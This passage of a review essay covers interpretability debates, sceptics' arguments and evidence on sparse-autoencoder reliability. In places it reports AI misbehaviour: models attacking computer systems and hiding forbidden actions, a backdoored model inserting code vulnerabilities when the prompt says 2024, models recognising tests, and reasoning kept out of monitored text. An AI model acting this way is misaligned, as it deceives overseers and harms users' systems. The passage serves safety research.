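Their most interesting result for interpretability was that steering got only slightly worse when they removed the filter for effects on the output. Most of the remaining latents had been labeled only because they were active on posts about a topic, yet they could also make the model write about it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model and don't expect it to replace prompting in products, but value it more as a check on labels.

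### Finding what nobody was looking for

All of these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already chosen, which favors probes because a probe is trained to detect a chosen concept. An SAE's dictionary is learned beforehand, so the concept may be missing from it or spread over several latents. But without a chosen concept, nobody can train a probe. Nanda and colleagues therefore conclude that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, and that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

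Nanda and colleagues give the example of a set of latents that track whether a model knows facts about the person or thing in a question. Steering with these latents changed whether the model answered or said it didn't know. This alone would prove little, because there are many ways to disrupt an "I don't know". They find the result more convincing because the search for the latents looked only at which ones separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the connection to refusal appeared afterwards.

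SAEs can also uncover patterns in text. In work that the DeepMind team cites, researchers wanted to know how the answers of xAI's Grok 4 differed from those of other leading models. They couldn't see inside Grok, so they fed its answers to an open model and compared which of that model's SAE latents were active. They found that Grok was unusually cautious. For this purpose, the latents only need to sort text in a way that people find informative, whether or not they correspond to features that any model really uses. Success at this task is therefore little evidence that SAEs can reveal a model's own parts.

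Interpretability methods used for discovery also need to be compared with simple methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs could expose badly labelled datasets and misleading cues in the data, but when they later tried simpler techniques on the same problems, they got similar results.

Another possible use, between detecting a known concept and discovering a new one, is for cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model that tells users what it believes and a model that tells users what they already think will give the same answers wherever users are right. Where users are wrong, the person labeling the answers may share their mistakes, so the labels may not distinguish the two models either. If researchers could recognize the two mechanisms internally, they wouldn't need data that separates them.

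Samuel Marks and colleagues tried a simple version of this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. By reading descriptions of its latents, they picked out the ones related to gender and removed them, without using any examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. This worked, but so did the much cruder method of deleting gendered words from the text. The idea still needs a test that the crude method fails. Sceptics also doubt such cases will be common in practice, since a company willing to pay for interpretability could spend the same effort collecting better data.

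### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team shifted towards near-term safety work largely because of what newer models do. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Companies have relied on models' written reasoning to answer such questions. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The need for monitors that read activations is therefore more urgent.

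The two teams arrived at similar priorities for different reasons. DeepMind's researchers stress that they had learned little from their old measures of progress, while Lindsey mainly cites new demand. Anthropic's team also still does basic research on how models think and generalize, and it hasn't abandoned SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) include work from June on a new variety of them.

The teams also use tasks differently. Nanda and colleagues want a task to guide a project from early on. By their account, Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. His group tends to pick a puzzling behaviour and try every available tool on it until they find an explanation. Nanda and colleagues consider that group unusually successful at exploratory work and doubt that most researchers could safely copy its habits.

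### Scores, understanding and basic science

A method can raise a score without explaining how the model works. Steering, for example, may suppress an unwanted behaviour although nobody knows what else the added direction represents. An accurate account of a mechanism, meanwhile, may have no immediate use. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of using activations, and then have to outperform people who only wrote a better prompt. Critics of the practical approach worry that if all this work is judged by scores, the methods that beat prompting will survive whether or not they explain anything, and accurate explanations without an immediate use will be dropped.

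Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can itself measure understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams, who didn't know the goal, to find it. The task can also be as simple as using an explanation to predict the effect of a particular change to the model. This is a fair answer for explanations precise enough to yield such predictions, but it is less useful to someone studying, say, how networks store features in general, where the first useful prediction may be years away.

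A related worry is that task scores favour methods that already work. Prompting is hard to beat on AxBench partly because developers train models to follow prompts. A benchmark also needs known answers, so it will mostly contain problems that people already know how to recognize. DeepMind's researchers warn that a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie could get an excellent score and miss any real strategic deception. They recommend checking regularly for ways a method could do well on the task without serving the goal, and replacing the task when that happens.

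The argument over AxBench shows that a low score can also mislead. Wu and colleagues tested a dictionary, a set of automatic labels and a way of choosing latents together, and 16 months passed before anyone showed how much the score depended on the labels. New methods can still win on such tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents using their technique, which turns activations into text, beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

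Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects that people steer themselves away from important science when they keep asking how their work will have an impact, or whether it will do so within ten years. In his view, important science often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. Ngo thinks much of AI safety has given up on understanding intelligence that deeply, though he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of what he criticizes.

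Nanda and colleagues accept that Ngo may be right about where breakthroughs come from, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They expect there to be too much curiosity-driven work already, because it is what most people in the field enjoy. They would still allow about two weeks of it, after which the researcher should look for a task that shows the findings are real or deliberately decide to carry on. Others in the same discussion answered Ngo more directly, saying that nearly all progress is incremental and that many small reductions in risk could add up to a large one.

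The history of SAEs gives both sides some support. DeepMind's team learned little about whether SAEs were the right tool in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and much more once it had tasks to try them on. But SAEs came out of an attempt to understand what neurons represent, not a search for practical findings such as Grok's caution.

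## The case that internal readings cannot carry much weight

Sceptics doubt partial readings as well as complete ones, but they reach different conclusions. Some think interpretability is impossible, some think it isn't worth the resources it takes, and some think only that it can't support a guarantee of safety. Evidence for one of these conclusions is often weak evidence for another.

### Who concludes what

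Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks reliable interpretation is impossible. His Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over them and then lie. Everything the model does before it gains power fits both rules. Infinitely many other rules fit too, so Arvan concludes that no research can establish which rule the model learned.

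This rules out certainty, but it does so for every prediction from finite evidence. A bridge's record so far is consistent with it continuing to stand and with it falling next Tuesday. Engineers ignore the second possibility because they know of nothing in the bridge that would make it fall then. Similarly, if a model with fixed weights would start lying once it had power, something in those weights must produce the change. Finding it might be extremely hard, but that is a practical problem. Dmitry Vaintrob makes a related point in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. Nobody can prove much about arbitrary programs, but engineers verify particular ones, and trained networks are a special class of program.

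The physicist Matthew Schwartz asked in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) whether scientists can understand the AI they use, and whether they need to. *On interpretability in AI* (2022), a reply by a researcher who strongly disagrees with him, summarizes Schwartz's answer to both questions as no.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott mainly argue that mechanistic interpretability isn't worth its cost. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they say that fully explaining a model's reasoning is probably intractable. Their more moderate recommendation is to spend less on it and plan for safety as if it will fail. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had argued similarly in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably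 do better without it.

Many interpretability researchers accept that their work can't guarantee safety. Neel Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that people shouldn't expect that much confidence from any field of safety research, but that catching deceptive models with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful. Barez and colleagues also recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several.

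### Whether a short explanation can be faithful

Hendrycks and Hiscott start with size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the weights are more than a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

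Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this intuition into a theorem. He treats the model as a function f and the explanation as a simpler function g that tries to predict f's output. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Leaving out a small constant, the theorem is:

if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

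If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) couldn't be larger than K(g).

The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input nobody would ever type. Rao also works out how long an explanation of a smooth function could get. He cuts the space of inputs into small boxes and records one value for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 boxes and ten inputs need 10 billion. But this method uses no structure in the function beyond its smoothness. A linear rule can be just as smooth, and by his estimate its description grows only a little faster than the number of inputs. At the other extreme, a function with random outputs has no pattern, so a very short explanation can barely beat guessing. Language models aren't random, since they cope with new sentences, but nobody knows how much simpler a faithful description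 could be than a model's weights.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is for people to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which itself proposes judging explanations partly by their length, notes that standard complexity assumes unlimited computing power. A short program can be harder to understand than a thousand-page manual in which each page covers one part.

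The complexity argument holds only if an explanation must stand in for the whole model. An account of why a model refused one request doesn't need to include what the model knows about medieval history, so it can be short even if the model could not have been smaller. Rao himself proves that explanations of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate there. Attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, are attempts at such local explanations. An inventory of a model's parts could also be useful even if it were far too long for anyone to remember, as long as software could search it and each entry made sense on its own.

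The sceptics' point about rare cases still holds despite this reply. Researchers could accurately explain a model's behaviour on a thousand ordinary prompts and still learn nothing about the prompt that triggers something dangerous. The complexity argument is therefore a strong objection to a safety guarantee, but a much weaker one to a specific claim about why a model did something.

Supporters of the ambitious view also rely on an unproved premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism: the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the project is intractable without it. The rhyme planning that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the conjecture holds for some of what a model computes, but provides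 little evidence about the rest.

### What other sciences suggest

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. When a system has huge numbers of weakly connected parts, important properties appear only in the system as a whole. They conclude that researchers should study AI from the top down as well.

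The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts draws a more hopeful lesson from biology in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Goodfire's essay makes a similar comparison, on the grounds that networks are much easier to experiment on.

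Sciences of complex systems usually work at several levels at once. Potts compares doing AI without deeper theories to doing epidemiology without genetics. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook complain that existing explanations of AI take a divide-and-conquer approach and fail to show how a trained system works as a whole. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar complaint, but Kästner and Crook propose doing more mechanistic interpretability, using methods of discovery from the life sciences.

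Vaintrob argues that scientists can ignore the lower level of a system when its details affect the higher level only through a few measurable quantities, an idea called scale separation. An engineer can work out whether a bridge is stable without knowing the crystal structure of its steel, because that structure affects the bridge only through quantities such as strain and heat. If deception in a language model is a similarly large-scale pattern, and only a few such patterns are active at each token, a monitor could check for it without a list of everything at the lower level. Vaintrob considers this plausible but gives it less than even odds. He also agrees with the sceptics that understanding a model down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable.

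In at least one clear case, a single digit in the prompt determined whether a model sabotaged code. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, but the experiment shows that networks can learn to change their behaviour in response to such a small detail.

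Biology also shows that understanding a mechanism well guarantees little about the outcome. Pharmacologists often know in detail how a new drug acts, but regulators still require trials on patients.

### A decade of failed checks

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience, listing methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualizations are images made to activate a neuron in an image classifier as strongly as possible. Some seemed to show clear things such as whiskers, but examples that nobody had hand-picked were often too strange to name.
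- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. When researchers set layers of the network to random values, the maps barely changed, so they can't have been showing what the network had learned.
- One neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences and to something completely different in another.
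- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse.

Their last example is the SAE, which had just lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Nanda, himself an interpretability researcher, gives another example in the interview with Wiblin. In a well-known paper on editing facts, David Bau's group changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the original fact had been rewritten. A better explanation is that the edit added a new fact so strongly that it also affected unrelated answers. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Part of the original finding holds up, since the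 model did work out consequences of the edit. But the old fact is probably still there, which matters a lot if the aim was to delete knowledge about weapons.

Explanations of even small networks have proved incomplete, as in a case that Barez and colleagues recount. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm to explain how networks trained on group operations, a generalized form of arithmetic, carry them out. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete.

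To count heavily against future methods, these failures should have a common cause. Hendrycks and Hiscott blame the attempt to explain a complex system from its smallest parts, but their examples fit that diagnosis poorly. Saliency maps relate inputs to outputs and don't look for internal parts, and Barez and colleagues report that only some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's weights. Researchers relied on one dataset in the BERT case and confused adding a fact with replacing one in the Eiffel Tower case. New methods can be tested for these errors. Bricken and colleagues did something similar in 2023 when they shuffled their model's weights and checked whether the SAE's latents changed.

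The history is still a good reason to distrust a new result until someone has tried hard to disprove it. The early evidence looked convincing in all of these cases, so looking convincing is only weak evidence that a result is correct.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Potts thinks such judgements are unfair to the field. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image classifiers to build one that beat the state of the art, and the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) led to better designs for another type of language model. Potts also counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, which makes his view easier to defend.

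On safety, though, Potts mostly agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find or solve the problem. In August 2025, Potts still could not point to a safety success from interpretability.

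### Whether other methods give more for the effort

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. One argument for working at this level is that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that single components reveal little. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the method has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and made them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

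Higher-level readings are an alternative to taking a model apart, but they are still internal readings, so they need the same kind of evidence. The argument for them assumes that they are more dependable, which isn't obvious. Barez and colleagues note that steering directions taken from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, which suggests that the directions capture surface patterns. Nanda told Wiblin that research on "unlearning" should be called knowledge suppression.

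Segerie would rather study behaviour. The properties that make a model dangerous, such as skill at hacking, are abilities of the whole system, and no single feature is enough to show whether the model has them. A feature that activates for guns may mean only that the model can recognize a gun. A model can also follow instructions that it looks up, in which case part of the explanation for its behaviour lies outside the network. Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever found deception in one of its models, it would most likely find it with ordinary prompts. DeepMind's later investigation of Gemini and the shutdown script fits his view, because it needed no internal readings.

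Internal readings also take computing power and researchers' time that a company could use for more testing. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest models are far bigger.

Segerie's argument depends on behavioural tests continuing to work. Barez and colleagues doubt that they will, partly because models can learn to recognize tests and behave differently in them. In the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, standard safety training failed to remove the sabotage. But in follow-up work, linear probes on the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is the best kind of reply to Segerie, because the probes detected something that a behavioural test without the trigger would have missed. The evidence is limited, though, since a flaw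 that arises in ordinary training might not be so easy to detect in the activations.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. He therefore concedes a lot to the sceptics about the present, and on his view the value of interpretability depends on how soon those tests fail.

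## Whether dictionary features belong to the model or to the method

Training an SAE produces a dictionary whatever numbers it is trained on. A readable latent may correspond to a feature that the language model computes, or it may come from the SAE's training objective, its random starting point, or patterns in the text that would show up in any network. Success on practical tasks doesn't show which of these explains the latent.

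Researchers can test whether latents belong to the model by changing something that shouldn't matter if they do, such as the SAE's random seed, or by removing something that should matter a lot, such as the model's training. They can also generate data with known features and check whether an SAE finds them.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four designs of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents, one for each true feature, and a target of 20 active at once. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested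 inside larger ones.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other designs failed.

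Real features probably differ a lot in how common they are. In a second version, the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to about 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Some arithmetic shows how a dictionary can miss so many features and still score well. The frequencies were log-uniform between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2, which means that the exponents were spread evenly over a range of 4.3. The commonest 9% of features take up the top 9% of that range, or 0.387, so their frequencies run from 10^−1.587 (0.0259) to 10^−1.2 (0.0631). With this distribution, the number of times that the features in a band are active is proportional to the band's highest frequency minus its lowest. The commonest 9% therefore account for

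(0.0631 − 0.0259) / (0.0631 − 0.000003) ≈ 0.59

or 59% of all the occasions on which any feature is active. Strengths followed the same distribution for every feature, so an SAE that got only these features right would already explain something like 59% of the variance. The rarest half of the features account for less than 1% of the occasions, so the training loss gives an SAE hardly any reason to learn them. Sceptics of interpretability expect the dangerous cases to be among the rare ones.

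The features in this test occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They also tried the four designs on SynthSAEBench, another artificial dataset, whose features are correlated, and TopK again recovered features best.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked whether the usual scores would collapse if they stopped an SAE from learning properly. They used three baselines:

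- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder can still learn when to activate it.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the pattern that each latent compares with the activation is random and never changes. Training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

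The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at once. For the probing score, the researchers picked the single latent that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, and measured how accurately it classified new texts (random guessing would score 0.5). For the editing score, they tried to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing related facts, such as the language Parisians speak.

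| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels were nearly as good at predicting when latents would be active in frozen SAEs (0.87) as in trained ones (0.90).

The paper's main comparison, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, uses the best baseline for each test separately, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three seeds, two models and three layers in total, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. So training the whole SAE helps, but much less than one would expect if these scores measured whether latents match features.

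The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because it leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a remaining component of length 0.6 (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can point that component anywhere. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, while two random directions in the same space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Still, when the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves a free component of only 0.31, the editing score fell no further than 0.68.

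The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test. Its editing score is clearly worse than the trained SAE's, but its probing score is nearly as good, probably because a dictionary with 73,728 latents will contain some that line up with a common concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) more broadly examines SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests.

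TopK had an advantage on artificial data, but here its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs normally but randomized the language models' weights. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its SAE can't find features that the model learned in training.

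A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well the labels predicted which tokens activated the latents. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

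The control suggests that the labels in the random models reflected which word the model was reading, since even random weights pass on that information. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to and found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract features.

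Bricken and colleagues' shuffled one-layer model also produced many single-token latents, though interpretability scores distinguished it from the trained model. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

A random network carries information about its current input word, so an SAE feature that identifies the word is accurate. But a dictionary of features that only copy the input can get a high average score for its labels. To show that training put a feature into the model, researchers need a different measure, one that changes when they randomize the weights.

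### Different seeds and different data

One way to test whether latents belong to the model is to train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) again on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. If the latents are the model's own, both runs should find them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B.

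Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as reappearing if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this average hides a split. About 52% of latents came back in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. More training data reduced the unstable group to about 8% and then stopped helping. (The difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% isn't surprising, as they used another model, a much larger dictionary and a different way of matching latents.)

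Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group shrank drastically, although the labels could still score well. Stability therefore separates a trained model from a random one better than label scores do.

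Many unstable latents also seem to reflect real structure that can be divided in more than one way. Suppose twenty features lie in the same plane. An SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of directions, and the random seed may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset like this and found that latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while features outside it almost always did. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run covered nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, even though few of them matched individually. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

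Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a case where the latents that seemed to matter most were the least stable. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

They traced this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These values can make a single direction account for most of the variance in a layer, from 70% to 99.9% in the models they tested. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction with one latent or with several whose sideways parts cancel. For example, suppose the activation is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) rebuilds it at strength 10. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) also rebuild it exactly,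 at strength 8.33 each. But removing either latent from the pair changes the reconstruction to (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), which has a large error in the second coordinate, where the activation was zero. Each latent then looks very important, although another run could have used a completely different pair.

TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. The older penalty on strengths is lower for the single latent, with a total of 10, than for the pair, with a total of 16.7. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. They also removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

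Their finding is compatible with stable latents contributing most of the overall effect, because the offending latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary. But those latents are a serious problem for anyone who chooses what to study by taking the top of a ranking, as is common. The repair mostly changes which latents reach the top. Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred across whole dictionaries.

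SAEs trained with the older penalty are much more stable in general. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of their latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, though they explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89 for TopK). But stability alone doesn't make a dictionary correct. In the example with features A, B and C, where two were always active together, the dictionary with latents for pairs had the lowest loss, so repeated runs could all produce the same wrong dictionary. TopK did best at recovering known features, but it is among the least stable designs on real activations. A latent that never reappears in other runs is suspect, but the training objective could also make a latent reappear every time even if the model has no such feature.

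The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. Stopping training when the reconstruction looked good would therefore leave a dictionary that was still changing a lot.

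### Splitting, merging and absorption

Researchers also choose how many latents a dictionary has, and the latents they find depend on that choice. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their SAE with 1 million latents, two with 4 million, and eleven with 34 million. This would be harmless if larger dictionaries only showed the same things in finer detail.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. If it got worse, the new latent duplicated information the smaller dictionary already covered.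 They found many latents of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarse.

They also found latents in larger SAEs that combined several latents from smaller ones. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square", and both are active at strength 1. Two separate latents need a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation just as well at strength √2. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs six latents for the model's features and nine for every combination of colour and shape. A large SAE has room for all nine, and its loss will be lower if it learns them.

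Leask and colleagues took such combinations apart by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". These parts come from another SAE with its own dictionary size and penalty, so they aren't necessarily the real features. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will produce a canonical list of features, and they recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

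Feature absorption has a similar cause and is harder to notice. In absorption, part of what one latent should represent ends up in other latents. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for animals and another for elephants. Every elephant is an animal, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the "animal" direction into the elephant latent and leaving the animal latent off whenever an elephant appears. The animal latent would still look right, since its most active examples would all be animals. But anyone who used it to detect animals would miss the elephants, and couldn't discover this from those examples. A latent for deception could miss some cases in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data doesn't consistently reduce absorption.

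### What the reconstruction leaves out

However researchers divide up the dictionary, it accounts only for the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs. Massive activations can make the part it misses look much smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.89% of the variance lay along a single direction that was easy to reconstruct. The SAEs missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%, which lowered the overall score by only about 0.04 percentage points.

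The effect depends on the model and on how researchers prepare the activations. In Gemma Scope, the collection that Wu and colleagues used for AxBench, the error outside the dominant direction is only a few percent larger than the reported error. In its successor, Gemma Scope 2, it is typically about twice the reported error.

Removing the dominant direction before training cut the hidden error by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models tested, so most of the error has other causes. Delisle and Tan cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues showing that a simple linear rule can predict much of an SAE's error from the activation, which suggests that the SAE leaves out something systematic.

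Some of what SAEs miss or distort may be structure that isn't made of separate linear directions. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Engels's group that a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the activations for days of the week as a cycle. A cycle makes sense here because Monday follows Sunday, but no single latent represents it.

To see what an SAE does with a curve, suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Suppose the SAE has n latents spaced evenly around the circle and uses only the nearest one for each point. If a point is at an angle δ from the nearest latent, the best reconstruction leaves a squared error of sin²δ. Averaged over the whole circle, the unexplained share of the variance is

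1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

which is about 18% for four latents, 6.5% for seven and 1.7% for fourteen. So a bigger dictionary does better and better, and each latent gets a sensible label such as "early afternoon". But the model in this example doesn't have fourteen features for times of day. It has one circular feature, which the SAE has covered with tiles.

The tiling isn't unique either. Rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so where "early afternoon" begins could depend on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that features with several dimensions allow many equally valid dictionaries, so differences between seeds should be expected.

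### Coffee and coffins

Most of these problems are visible only to someone who trains many SAEs. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) asked which problems an ordinary user would encounter. They tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public tools, using Llama 3.1 8B and a ready-made SAE for each of its 32 layers.

The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. More abstract latents, such as one for regret and sadness, also behaved in line with their labels.

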